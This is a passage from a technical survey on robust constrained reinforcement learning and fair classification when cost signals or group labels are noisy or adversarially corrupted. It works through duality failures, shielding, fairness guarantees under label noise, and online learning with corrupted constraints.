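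If the cap is 1 and each state has a single cost, the worst case is that the robot's most-visited state is the blind one. A policy that starts in a random state and spreads its time evenly over 50 states spends 0.2 in each, so it needs a margin of only 0.2, whereas a policy that stays in one state needs a margin of 10. The plan therefore favours policies that spread their time across states, much like the quantiliser of Everitt and colleagues, and it depends just as much on the assumed number of corrupt states.

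### Why the multiplier method can fail

Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its cost on one axis and its reward on the other. In the ordinary problem, these points fill a convex region, meaning one without dents, because for any two policies, some third policy achieves any chosen weighted average of the discounted time they spend on each state and action. Solving the problem for a fixed multiplier is like sliding a line of fixed slope until it just touches the region. Because the region is convex, some slope touches it at the best feasible point. The multiplier problem then has the same value as the constrained problem, a property called strong duality. The standard proof also requires at least one policy whose cost is strictly below the budget.

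In the robust problem, the worst model depends on the policy and may differ between reward and cost. Wang and colleagues proved that the region of time shares can then be non-convex, so the standard proof of strong duality no longer works, though strong duality could still hold. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a two-state example in which strong duality fails.

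The two states could be a workshop and a cooling bay. Each step in the workshop earns a reward of 1, and each step in the bay earns nothing. In the workshop, the robot can stay or try to leave. An attempt to leave succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability between 25% and 75%. From the bay, the robot always returns to the workshop one step later. The discount factor is 0.5. The constraint requires a minimum amount of discounted time in the bay, which works the same way as a maximum cost.

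In the worst case for reward, attempts to leave usually succeed, but in the worst case for cooling they usually fail. The robust problem guards against both cases, although they can't occur in the same world. Let x be the chance that the robot tries to leave at each step in the workshop. Ma and colleagues' formulas then simplify to a guaranteed reward of 16/(8 + 3x) and a guaranteed cooling time of 2x/(8 + x). For a required cooling time of 0.1, the results are as follows.

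| Chance of trying to leave | Guaranteed reward | Guaranteed cooling time | Score at multiplier 2.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.755 |
| 0.42 | 1.727 | 0.1 | 1.727 |
| 1 | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |

The best feasible policy is in the middle row, and no multiplier selects it. Below about 2.45 the highest score goes to never leaving, which violates the constraint. Above it the highest score goes to always trying to leave, which wastes reward. At 2.45 itself the two extremes tie, and the right answer scores lower than either. (Ma and colleagues print a much larger gap of 21/22, but they calculate it for a required cooling time of 1. No policy can guarantee more than 2/9.)

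The courier's loop also alternated between two extremes, and its average was right. The robot can do something similar if it chooses one extreme before each run and keeps to it. Choosing to always try to leave in 45% of runs guarantees an average cooling time of 0.1 and a reward of 1.755, which is better than the middle row. Ma and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved strong duality for policies of this type, but they object that using such policies changes the problem. It also changes what the constraint protects, because the robot never cools down in the other 55% of runs.

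Training can get stuck even when the multiplier is right. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two models. Moving towards the better policy improves the objective in one model but worsens the constraint in the other. The two effects cancel, so training stays where it is.

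These problems come from uncertain dynamics. If only the costs are uncertain, the worst-case cost is the largest of several quantities that are each proportional to time shares, so the region is convex and the multiplier method is exact again. A 2026 paper by Kitamura and colleagues also lists problems with known dynamics and uncertain costs among those where gradient-based training finds the best policy. For a corrupted cost signal, then, choosing a set that contains the true cost is harder than computing the worst case.

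### Methods that avoid the multiplier

The 2024 paper proposes the epigraph method, which turns the objective into one more constraint. The designer picks a target for the objective and tests whether any policy meets the target and all the constraints in the worst case. If one does, the designer tightens the target, and if none does, the designer loosens it. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests narrow a range of 10 to about 0.01.

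In each test, the algorithm finds the requirement that the current policy violates most and changes the policy to reduce that violation. It uses one gradient at a time, so two gradients cannot cancel each other out. It assumes that the designer can compute worst-case costs and their gradients accurately, and that the robot has some chance of starting in every state.

Kitamura and colleagues originally claimed that this method finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of worst-case evaluations roughly proportional to 1/ε⁴, but they have since withdrawn the claim in an erratum. The 2026 paper explains why, using an example with three states, two actions and two possible models. Always taking the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always taking the second has a worst-case cost of 0.505. Training that starts from the second policy and takes small steps stays close to that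 policy. The paper also proves that finding a near-optimal policy for a robust constrained problem can be NP-hard even with rectangular dynamics.

The search over targets is still valid if another procedure can carry out each test reliably. In experiments on randomly generated problems with five constraints, the method quickly found feasible policies with low objective costs in all three settings, averaged over ten runs. A multiplier method failed to find a feasible policy in one of the robust settings, and averaging its successive policies failed in another. These results are still evidence that the method often works, but it is no longer guaranteed to work on a new problem.

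Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, drop the epigraph method's search over targets and minimise the larger of the scaled-down objective and the worst violation. Their algorithm took 49 to 177 seconds on four test problems, compared with 191 to 620 for the epigraph method. They claim it finds a feasible policy within ε of the best after a number of updates proportional to 1/ε², if the designer knows how far inside the budget the best policy stays. This claim, too, is hard to reconcile with the 2026 hardness proof, which covers cases where each update takes little computation.

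Ma and colleagues' algorithm, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization, has a weaker guarantee. Each round, it computes the policy's worst-case reward and its worst-case value on every constraint. If a constraint is violated by more than a set tolerance, the next update targets only that constraint. If all constraints are within tolerance but the reward is below a recorded floor, the update targets the reward. Otherwise, the algorithm saves the policy and resets the floor to that policy's worst-case reward.

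The proof makes three assumptions:

- The estimates of worst-case values are accurate.
- Every policy has at least some minimum chance of visiting each state, even in its own worst case.
- For every state and action, any two models in the set are within a total variation distance c of each other.

After T rounds, the expected loss of reward is then at most a term that shrinks like 1/√T plus a term proportional to c. The bound on constraint violations has the same form. Only the first term disappears with more training. An earlier version of the paper left out the second term, and Ma and colleagues added it after reviewers found the error.

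The second term is a serious limitation for a safety constraint. The theorem permits a larger violation the more the models in the set differ, and those differences are the reason the designer wanted a robust method. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary method trained on one central model should have the same kind of error, so the case for their algorithm depends mostly on their experiments.

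In one of these, a robot crosses a grid of four by six squares, with a short path beside dangerous squares and a longer path away from them. The robot trained on a floor where every move succeeded and was tested on a slippery one. The robust algorithm learned the longer path, while the non-robust version learned the short one. In a second test, a car had to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit of 0.06. When gravity rose from 0.0025 to 0.003, the robust policy broke the limit much less often. In a third, a simulated running robot had an energy limit. A robust method without the constraint scored highest but exceeded the limit. Within the limit, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization scored higher than a robust multiplier method.

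All of these methods look for a policy that chooses its action from the current state alone. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, prove that such policies can be worse than policies with memory, because the best action may depend on how much of the budget the robot has already used. Their algorithm adds the remaining budget to the state. The number of simulator samples it needs grows roughly as |S||A|H⁵/ε², where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and H is the number of steps per run, so doubling the length of a run multiplies the number of samples by about 32. The resulting policy violates the constraint by at most ε and earns, to within ε, at least as much as any policy that meets the constraint on every possible run.

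Once policies have a memory, the designer also has to decide whether to assume the opponent has one. Ganguly and Ghosh give a policy that exactly meets its constraint if the opponent fixes the probabilities before the run, but violates it if the opponent can react to earlier events in the run. A worn wheel is like the fixed opponent, and a person who interferes with the robot during a run may be like the reactive one. A guarantee against the reactive opponent also covers the fixed one.

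### Robust shielding

A shield restricts the robot's actions directly, both during training and afterwards, whereas other methods train a policy and rely on a theorem about the policy that training ends up with. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield for a robot whose dynamics are unknown, under the constraint that the probability of ever breaking a safety rule must be at most p.

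The method first uses a simulator to sample each action many times in every state, and calculates a range for each transition probability. For each state, it then calculates how low the robot can guarantee to keep its risk of breaking the rule. During a run, the shield tracks a violation budget, which is the risk that the robot may still take. This budget starts at p. Before each action, the robot assigns a budget to every state that could come next. Each assigned budget must be at least the guaranteed risk for that state, and their worst-case average must not exceed the current budget.

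Suppose the current risk budget is 2%. An action leads to a wet floor with a probability between 10% and 20%, and otherwise to a dry corridor where a careful robot never fails. On the wet floor, even the most careful behaviour fails up to 5% of the time. The worst-case risk is 20% × 5% = 1%, so the shield allows the action. If the robot assigns none of the budget to the corridor, it can take a risk of up to 10% on the wet floor. A shield that used a single estimate of 10% for the probability of reaching the wet floor would allow a risk of up to 20% on it. If the true probability were 20%, the total risk could reach 4%, twice the budget.

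Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows is safe under every model in the set, and that using the shield loses little or no reward compared with the best policy that is safe under all of those models. If the ranges all contain the true probabilities, the safety guarantee applies to the real robot. The experiments used ranges based on between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, with 95% confidence that all the ranges were correct.

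The tests covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and the game Pacman. Every robust shield the method could build met the required safety level. Shields based on single estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. The measurements were fairly rough, with three training runs per setting and 15 test episodes each, but they agree with the proof.

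Data cannot show that an event is impossible. After 100 trials without a slip, a single 95% range of the type used here still includes slip probabilities up to 3.6%, and after 20,000 it includes probabilities up to 0.018%. The designer therefore has to know in advance which transitions can occur, or assume a minimum probability for those that do.

The method also assumes that the labels marking states as unsafe are correct. If the blind state described earlier lacks this label, the shield treats a visit there as harmless, however many samples it has. More samples narrow the ranges, and the reported confidence stays at 95%, but that confidence applies to where the robot goes, not to whether the labels are right.

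### Is the worst case too cautious?

The usual objection to robust optimisation, that it is too cautious, also applies here. Rectangularity makes the problem worse by allowing everything to go wrong at once. In the 2026 paper, Kitamura and colleagues accept that it can produce overly conservative policies, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call this caution a typical limitation of robust methods when data are scarce. In a slippery version of Pacman, small samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the required safety level.

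One reply is to shrink the set by linking the errors. Chow and colleagues' uncertainty budget does this for costs. If a robot expects to visit each of ten states once, and each cost may be up to 0.02 too low, the full worst case adds 0.2. Capping the sum of the errors at 0.06 reduces the worst case to 0.06. The cap makes no difference if the robot makes all ten visits to the same state, because a single error of 0.02 then counts ten times. Grand-Clément describes several ways of linking errors in the dynamics, including one called "lightning does not strike twice", which limits how many errors can occur. Linking errors in the dynamics can bring back the computational difficulties that rectangularity was meant to avoid.

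The designer could instead minimise the largest regret across the worlds in the set, rather than maximise the reward in the worst world. A very bad world where no policy does well would then have less influence on the plan. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimising the largest regret is NP-hard even under rectangularity.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues reply that the caution is temporary. As samples accumulated in their experiments, the ranges narrowed and rewards approached those of a shield that knew the true probabilities. This is a good answer when the uncertainty comes from small samples, but more readings from a faulty sensor do not correct its errors. A designer who narrows the set as they accumulate may exclude the true cost. Reducing the caution safely requires a separate check, such as a physical inspection for damage.

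## Fairness constraints measured with wrong group labels

Suppose a bank uses a classifier, a model that sorts cases into two classes, to decide which applicants get a loan. The bank wants the classifier to make few mistakes and to treat groups of applicants alike. The classifier is the policy, the difference in treatment between groups is the cost, and the largest difference the bank will accept is the budget, which the fairness literature calls the slack. The bank has to know each applicant's group to measure the difference, but its records may be wrong.

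*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives reasons why group labels may be wrong. People may hide their religion or sexual orientation in a survey, census data may be ten years old, and a researcher may have guessed someone's income group from a postcode. These errors exist before training starts, unlike those in a fairness audit that a company manipulates after training.

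Three definitions of equal treatment matter here:

- Demographic parity requires the same share of positive decisions in every group.
- Equality of opportunity requires the same true positive rate, which is the share of positive decisions among people who deserve one, such as applicants who would repay.
- Equalised odds also requires the same false positive rate, which is the share of positive decisions among people who don't deserve one.

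If 80% of one group would repay and 60% of another, a perfectly accurate classifier satisfies the second and third definitions but violates the first.

### How far the true groups can differ

In a hypothetical example, a bank has 1,000 applicants, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. Its records list 40 members of each group under the other, so the recorded groups still have 800 and 200 members. The bank approves half of each recorded group, so the measured difference in approval rates is zero.

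In the worst case, the approvals in recorded group B went to all 40 misfiled members of A and only 60 of the 160 correctly filed members of B. None of the 40 members of B filed under A were approved. The true approval rate for B is then 60 out of 200, or 30%, which is 20 points below the overall rate of 50%.

The 20 points come from the 20% of B's labels that are wrong. Wang and colleagues compare each group's rate with the overall rate, and prove that if the recorded groups meet the constraint within a slack s, the true groups meet it within s + γ. Here γ is the total variation distance between the people truly in the group and the people recorded in it. The bound holds because total variation is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any event, and being approved is an event.

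The bank usually can't calculate γ, since that would require knowing who is truly in each group. But Wang and colleagues prove that if the recorded group is the same size as the true one, γ is at most the share of the group's members whose label is wrong. The bank could estimate that share by checking a sample of records.

The formula fails without the condition on size. Suppose the records list all 200 members of B correctly but also list 200 members of A as B. No member of B is mislabeled, so the formula would give a distance of zero. But the bank could approve all 200 mislabeled people and none of the real members of B, and B's recorded approval rate would be 50%.

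For equality of opportunity, the share of wrong labels among people who deserve a positive decision is what matters. If a quarter of a group would repay a loan and 10% of the group's labels are wrong, up to 40% of the labels could be wrong among those who would repay, because all the errors could fall on them.

The bound holds for every classifier, including one that training has pushed towards the records with wrong group labels. Unlike the robot with a blind sensor, a loan classifier does not change which cases are in its data, so the share of wrong labels stays the same throughout training. That share could still change later if applicants learn which group does better and misreport their own group.

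Random errors in group labels distort the measured gap less than worst-case errors do. Suppose the true approval rates are 55% for A and 30% for B, and misfiled people are approved at the same rates as the rest of their true groups. The recorded rates are then 53.75% and 35%, so the recorded gap is 18.75 points, three quarters of the true 25. A bank that wants a true gap of at most 5 points can therefore require a recorded gap of at most 3.75. Wang and colleagues credit Lamy and colleagues (2019) with showing that lowering the allowed gap is enough when there are only two groups. They note that it may not be enough with more groups, or when the classifier takes the recorded group as an input.

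### The robust constraint

Tightening the slack to cover the worst case often fails. With a slack of 5 points and a distance of 20, the bank would need a measured difference of minus 15 points. Wang and colleagues instead apply distributionally robust optimisation to each group. They require the constraint to hold for every population within distance γ of the recorded group, and the true group is one of these. Any classifier that meets this robust constraint therefore meets the original one on the true groups.

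Training adds an opponent to the multiplier loop, which now has one multiplier for each group's worst-case violation. At each step, the opponent shifts weight between individual records to increase the violation, and the algorithm pulls the weights back if they have moved beyond the limit set by γ.

This protection can make the classifier less useful. By the total variation formula given earlier, a distance of 0.2 adds 20 points if the bank is certain to approve some applicants and certain to reject others. The bank could reduce this to 5 points by giving its weakest applicants a 40% chance of approval and its strongest a 65% chance. It could also approve everyone or no one. Each of these changes makes the constraint easier to meet because the classifier distinguishes less between applicants, but a classifier is usually useful because it makes such distinctions.

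### Soft group assignments

The distance γ leaves out much of what the bank may know about its errors. It allows any shift of a given size, even one that mixes up two groups nobody confuses. The paper's second method uses more detail about the errors and builds on fairness criteria that Kallus and colleagues published in 2020.

It needs a small trusted dataset that gives each person's true group and recorded group. The dataset doesn't have to contain anything else, such as income or repayment history. The bank uses the dataset to estimate how many of the people recorded in each group belong to each true group. The two groupings can be of different kinds. For example, Wang and colleagues suggest estimating the language people speak at home from their country of residence.

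Each person then gets a set of weights instead of a single group, such as 80% B and 20% A. The weights may depend on the recorded group, the decision and the true outcome. Many sets of weights fit the trusted data, because those data don't show whether the people recorded in the wrong group were mostly approved or mostly rejected. The method requires the fairness constraint to hold for every set that fits.

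Suppose a bank approved 100 of the 200 people recorded in group B. A trusted sample shows that 20% of the people recorded in B really belong to group A, but that everyone recorded in A belongs there. B then has 160 true members. At most 40 of the approvals went to members of A, so at least 60 went to true members of B, and B's true approval rate is at least 37.5%. The total variation method would have allowed for a rate as low as 30%.

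This guarantee requires a representative trusted sample. If the bank checks records only at its city branches and rural records contain different errors, the true weights may lie outside the set. Wang and colleagues prove that an idealised algorithm comes close to the best fair classifier, but it assumes a solver for a difficult optimisation problem and returns a random mixture of classifiers. Their experiments use a simpler algorithm that the proof does not cover.

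### The Adult and Credit experiments

Wang and colleagues tested both methods by corrupting the group labels in two public datasets. In Adult, which covers 48,842 people, the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The groups were white, black and other, and no group's true positive rate could be more than 5 percentage points below the overall rate. In Credit, which covers 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, the task is to predict who will default. The groups were three levels of education, and the constraint allowed a slack of 3 percentage points on true and false positive rates.

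At each noise level, from 10% to 50%, the researchers picked that share of the records at random and moved each one to a different, randomly chosen group. They averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. The table gives error rates, with the worst group's violation beyond the slack in brackets, in percentage points. A negative number means that every group's violation was smaller than the slack.

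| Wrong labels | Adult, total variation | Adult, soft groups | Credit, total variation | Credit, soft groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.2% (0.2) | 14.8% (−4.8) | 20.6% (−0.6) | 18.2% (0.0) |
| 20% | 20.0% (−4.5) | 15.7% (−4.8) | 20.9% (−0.8) | 18.2% (0.4) |
| 30% | 21.6% (−4.4) | 15.8% (0.2) | 21.2% (−0.6) | 19.8% (−2.5) |
| 40% | 20.9% (−1.9) | 18.8% (−1.6) | 21.0% (−1.7) | 21.3% (−2.8) |
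| 50% | 21.9% (−3.0) | 21.8% (0.4) | 21.1% (−1.5) | 21.1% (−1.4) |

Both methods enforced the constraint. The largest average violation was 0.4 points, and every positive figure was within one standard error of zero. The naive method, which treats the recorded labels as correct, always met the constraint on the recorded groups. On Adult, however, its violation on the true groups grew as the noise increased. Neither its measured fairness nor its accuracy would have revealed this, since its error rate stayed at about the 14.6% of a classifier trained with the true labels.

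The robust methods were much less accurate. About 24% of the people in Adult earn more than $50,000, so a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone is wrong 24% of the time and treats all groups alike. With half the labels wrong, both robust methods lost most of their advantage over that classifier. On Credit, where a classifier that makes the same prediction for everyone can achieve an error rate of about 22%, the total variation method did only slightly better even at 10% noise. The soft groups method was much more accurate than the total variation method at low noise, which suggests that the trusted sample is worth collecting when most labels are right.

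The Adult results are also slightly better than the theory justifies. About 85% of the people in that dataset are white, so moving records at random adds far more people to the small groups than it removes. At 10% noise, about a third of the people recorded as black are not. The recorded and true groups therefore differ in size, so the share of wrong labels no longer limits the distance between them. The total variation method probably still worked because the mislabeled people were much less unusual than in its worst case.

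An earlier version of the paper reports results for the naive method on a harder problem, predicting from 40,666 Boston police records whether officers had searched or frisked a person. Each person's race label was drawn at random from the racial make-up of the police district, which made 54% of the labels wrong. On the true groups, the naive method exceeded the slack by 14.4 points, compared with 4.8 points for a classifier with no fairness constraint. The comparison is rough because the standard errors are about 4 points each, but enforcing the constraint on bad labels may well have been worse than not enforcing one. The two robust methods met the constraint, but their error rates of 32.0% and 31.6% were close to the 32.1% that would come from predicting "no search" for everyone.

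### An adversary who chooses the labels

In these experiments, the wrong labels were chosen at random. *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2021) instead studies an adversary who knows the learning method, sees all the training data, and may change the group labels of any share c of the records. The limit now applies to the whole dataset instead of to each group. With c at 4% and 1,000 records, the adversary can change 40 labels, all of them among the 200 members of group B.

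Besides requiring fairness on the recorded groups, their method requires the classifier to make a minimum number of positive decisions in each group. Relabelling ten people can completely change a group's approval rate if the bank approves only ten people in it, but makes a modest difference if the bank approves 100.

The guarantee uses a known number a. For demographic parity, this is a lower limit on the share of all applicants who both belong to a given group and get approved by the best fair classifier. If the smallest group has 20% of the applicants and that classifier approves half of them, a is 0.1. Celis and colleagues measure fairness as the lowest group's approval rate divided by the highest, which must be at least t. With enough data, their classifier's accuracy is within about 2c of the best fair classifier's, and its true fairness ratio falls short of t by at most about

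8ct/(a − 2c).

The accuracy guarantee has a factor of 2 because the adversary can change any classifier's measured error by at most c. It can make the chosen classifier look better by c and the best one look worse by c.

The fairness guarantee is useful only when corruption is very rare. With t = 0.8, the "80% rule" from US employment practice, and a = 0.1, the true ratio is guaranteed to be at least about 0.73 if the adversary controls one label in a thousand. If the adversary controls one in a hundred, the formula gives a shortfall of 0.8, so the guaranteed minimum is zero.

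Celis and colleagues also prove limits for demographic parity and sufficiently flexible classifiers, which include most common types. No method can guarantee accuracy closer than c to that of the best fair classifier. When t is 1, no method can guarantee a fairness shortfall much below c(1 − 4a)/(10a) without an accuracy loss of roughly 25 points. They describe their guarantee as optimal up to a constant factor, but the constant is large. With one corrupted label in a thousand and a = 0.1, the limit on the fairness shortfall is about 0.0006 and their guarantee is about 0.08, so a much better method may be possible.

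If a has no minimum, even a tiny amount of corruption rules out useful guarantees. When t = 0.8, for example, no method can guarantee both a true ratio above 0.5 and an accuracy within 50 points of the best. The proofs resemble the mirror-worlds argument of Everitt and colleagues, except that the adversary has to relabel only a few people to make different populations look the same.

### An adversary who rewrites whole records

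*Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) changes two assumptions. The adversary can replace a person's whole record, including the features and true outcome as well as the group. But it can't choose which records to replace, because each one is selected at random with probability c.

They prove that for some sets of possible classifiers, every learning method can fail, however much data it has. Let m be the minority's share of the population. With a probability of at least one half, the learned classifier's gap in approval rates exceeds that of the best available classifier by at least

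c/(2m(1 − m)(1 − c)),

up to a maximum of 100 points. With 4% corruption and a minority of 20%, this is 13 points, and the classifier also makes at least 4 points more errors. With a minority of 2%, it is the full 100 points.

The proof uses two populations that differ only in two rare types of applicant. The learner must choose between two classifiers, each of which is fairer and more accurate in a different population. For every genuine record of a rare type, the adversary inserts on average one fake with the opposite outcome and the opposite group. The two populations then produce identical data, so the learner will choose the worse classifier for at least one of them.

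In a second construction, the learned classifier is as accurate as any available, but its gap is still c/(2m) larger than necessary, or 10 points in the same example. Testing its accuracy on clean data would not reveal a problem.

These results depend on a restricted choice of classifiers, so they are less bleak than they sound. Konstantinov and Lampert point out that a learner allowed to reject everyone can always be perfectly fair. They also show that relatively simple methods do as well as possible up to a constant factor, including one that minimises a weighted sum of error and unfairness on the corrupted data. Since a better algorithm can't remove the dependence on c/m, they argue for studying narrower kinds of corruption and for collecting data more strictly.

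### Randomised classifiers

In *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) keep essentially the same adversary but give the learner more classifiers to choose from. For each group, the learner may ignore the original classifier's decision with some probability and approve or reject at random instead. These small adjustments let the learner equalise the groups without switching to a completely different classifier.

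The effect on accuracy depends on the definition of fairness. For demographic parity, the loss at corruption rate c is at most 2c/(1 − c), or about 8 points at 4% corruption, which is of the same order as the unavoidable loss without any fairness constraint. For equality of opportunity, the loss can grow with the square root of c. In an example with c = 1%, the minority is 10% of the population. The adversary adds people to the minority group who deserve approval but look exactly like those who don't, and these additions make up about 17% of the deserving people recorded in that group. The learner must then either approve undeserving members of the minority or reject deserving members of the majority, and it loses at least 5 points of accuracy.

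An adversary can do even more damage under equalised odds. If the minority's share is no larger than c, the adversary can add a copy of each minority member with the opposite outcome. No classifier can then separate deserving from undeserving members of that group, and the constraint forces any classifier to fail in the same way on the majority. In the paper's example, the error rate for the majority is 50%.

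Blum and colleagues present this as a more optimistic view than Konstantinov and Lampert's, and it is more optimistic about accuracy. But they also change the learner's goal. Their classifier must be fair on the corrupted data, and their theorems limit only its loss of accuracy on the true population, so they don't guarantee that the true groups get equal treatment.

Suppose the bank's best classifier truly approves 50% of each group, and an adversary with 4% of the records inserts fake members of B whom this classifier would approve. The recorded approval rate for B rises to about 59%. The correction in the paper's proof then rejects about 15% of the B applicants whom the classifier would have approved. Both groups' recorded approval rates are now 50%, but the correction has lowered B's true rate to about 43%, creating a gap that did not exist before.

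## Online learning when costs are changed or misreported over time

Online learning is the study of learners that must choose well while they are still collecting data. A courier robot that learns on the job gets its cost readings trip by trip, whereas the bank trained its classifier once, on records that were already wrong. An adversary can therefore watch what the robot has learned and choose the next readings accordingly.

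### Regret and violation

*Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) studies learning over T episodes, such as delivery trips. Before each episode, an adversary who may know everything that has happened so far chooses the distributions of rewards and costs. The learner chooses a policy, runs it, and sees the reward and cost of only the actions it took, which is known as bandit feedback.

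The learner's regret is the total reward of the best fixed policy minus its own. The comparison covers only policies whose cost, averaged over all T episodes, is within the budget d. The learner's violation is

sum over episodes of max(0, expected cost of that episode's policy − d).

The aim is for both totals to grow more slowly than T, so that the average per episode shrinks towards zero.

Taking the maximum with zero stops safe episodes from cancelling unsafe ones. Stradi and colleagues point out that avoiding a collision today doesn't repair yesterday's crash. Suppose the courier, with its budget of 4, alternates between the fast route at cost 6 and the slow one at cost 2. Its violation would be zero if episodes could cancel, but under this definition it is 2 on every other trip, or 10,000 over 10,000 trips. A robot that tosses a coin before each trip to choose the route has a violation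 of zero, because its policy has an expected cost of 4 every time.

### The impossibility result

If the adversary can change the costs freely, no learner can keep both totals small. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved this in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, using a game with two actions and two kinds of day. The version below adds 1 to all their costs and to the budget, which makes the average budget 1 per day and changes nothing important.

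| | Calm day | Busy day |
|---|---|---|
| Fast route | reward 1, cost 0 | reward 1, cost 2 |
| Slow route | reward 0, cost 0 | reward −1, cost 0 |

The learner has to choose a route before it knows what kind of day it is. If at most half the days turn out to be busy, always going fast would have met the budget and earned 1 per day. The adversary prevents the learner from matching this by repeating two steps:

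1. Make every day busy until the learner's share of fast trips, counted from the beginning, is at most three quarters.
2. Make an equal number of days calm, then return to step 1.

If the learner never drops to three quarters, every day from then on is busy and its average cost ends up at 1.5 or more, well over budget. If it does drop, it has already given up too much reward. Suppose the first 100 days are busy, the learner goes fast on 75 of them, and the adversary then provides 100 calm days. Even if the learner goes fast on every calm day, it earns 175 from fast trips and loses 25 on slow ones, for a total of 150. Always going fast would have earned 200 at an average cost of exactly 1. In general, the learner's average reward is at most 7/8 at the end of each calm stretch, so its regret is at least an eighth of the number of days.

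The learner can't know on day 100 whether calm days are coming. Mannor and colleagues also worked out the average reward it can still guarantee, which is 1/2 in this game when half the days are busy.

According to *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025), later work responded by comparing the learner only with actions that satisfy the constraint in every round. This standard is much easier to meet. In the game above, the best fixed policy of that kind goes fast half the time and earns an average of 1/4.

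### Limiting how much the costs change

Stradi and colleagues keep the harder comparison and let the guarantee weaken as the costs become less stable. They measure instability with a number C, which they call the corruption. For the costs, they find the constant set of costs that best fits the whole run. They then add up how far the average cost of each action in each state lies from its constant value, over all episodes. They do the same for rewards, and C is the larger of the two totals. All costs and rewards for a single action lie between 0 and 1.

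If one route costs 0.2 in almost every episode but 0.7 in 40 of them, and nothing else changes, the best constant is 0.2 and C is 40 × 0.5 = 20. If Mannor's game is rescaled so that its values run from 0 to 1, and half the days are busy, C is T/2.

Their algorithm starts from the average cost it has observed for an action and subtracts a margin. After N visits, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the margin is

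1/√N + C/N + C/T.

The 1/√N term allows for ordinary sampling error. The C/N term allows for all the corruption having fallen on these N visits, and the C/T term covers the gap between the best-fitting constant and the average over the whole run. The algorithm adds a similar margin to each reward, then picks the policy with the highest reward among those that appear to meet the budget.

To avoid ruling out the best policy by mistake, the algorithm assumes the lowest costs that the evidence allows, whereas robust planning assumed the highest. With C = 100, the algorithm still treats an action as having zero cost after 100 visits, whatever the readings were, because C/N is 1. The learner is expected to exceed the budget while it learns, and the theorem limits the total excess.

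That limit is of order √T + C, for the regret and for the violation. The √T comes from adding up 1/√N over the run, and the C comes from adding up C/N. For T = 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, it gives:

| Corruption C | Limit on total violation | Average per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 0.11 |

If C stays at 1,000 while the run grows to a million episodes, the limit is 2,000, or 0.002 per episode. If C grows in proportion to T, as in Mannor's game, the limit per episode never falls to zero, which is consistent with the impossibility result.

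The table ignores large factors in the full bound, which multiplies C by the number of states, the number of actions and the logarithm of T. With ten states and two actions, a C of 100 contributes about 18,400, or 1.8 per episode, instead of 100. The table is therefore a fair guide to how the limit grows, but its figures are not safety guarantees.

### When nobody knows C

The algorithm requires C as an input. If the designer's guess is too high, the margins are too wide, policies that exceed the cost limit can appear to satisfy it, and the bound on constraint violation grows with the guess. If the guess is too low, the bound is unaffected, but the algorithm may exclude the best policy and lose reward. A designer who cares mostly about safety should therefore guess low, whereas in robust planning it is safer to overestimate the error.

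To avoid relying on a single guess, Stradi and colleagues run several copies of the algorithm with guesses of 2, 4, 8 and so on, which makes 14 copies for 10,000 episodes. In each episode, a master procedure picks one copy at random, follows its policy, and passes the results to that copy only. It then raises the probability of picking copies with high reward and little violation.

The master needs a heavy penalty on violation. Copies with high guesses allow unsafe policies, which often earn more, so a light penalty would lead the master to select those copies. In *Taming Adversarial Constraints in CMDPs* (NeurIPS 2025), Stradi and colleagues prove that a penalty of L/ρ per unit of violation is enough to cancel the gain, where L is the number of steps in an episode and ρ is how far inside the budget some policy can stay. With five steps and a ρ of 0.1, the penalty is 50 per unit. The designer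 has to know ρ or a lower limit on it. The result is again of order √T + C, with larger hidden factors.

### Later improvements

A weakness of this method is that C also counts changes in the rewards. If the costs are perfectly stable but the rewards vary freely, C can be as large as T and the guarantee is empty. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, remove this problem for bandits, which are problems with a single choice per round and no states. Their C counts only changes in the costs. (A related paper, *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026), deals with costs drawn from a fixed distribution.)

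If the learner sees the cost of every action after each round, including those it didn't take, both totals are again of order √T + C. The algorithm needs no copies because it leaves C out of its margins, so it may exclude the best strategy for a while. But the paper assumes that some strategy is within the budget by at least ρ in every round, so a mixture of that strategy and the best one remains available. After t rounds, the best strategy's share of the mixture can be ρ/(ρ + 2C/t). With ρ = 0.1 and C = 100, this share is 50% after 2,000 rounds and 83% after 10,000.

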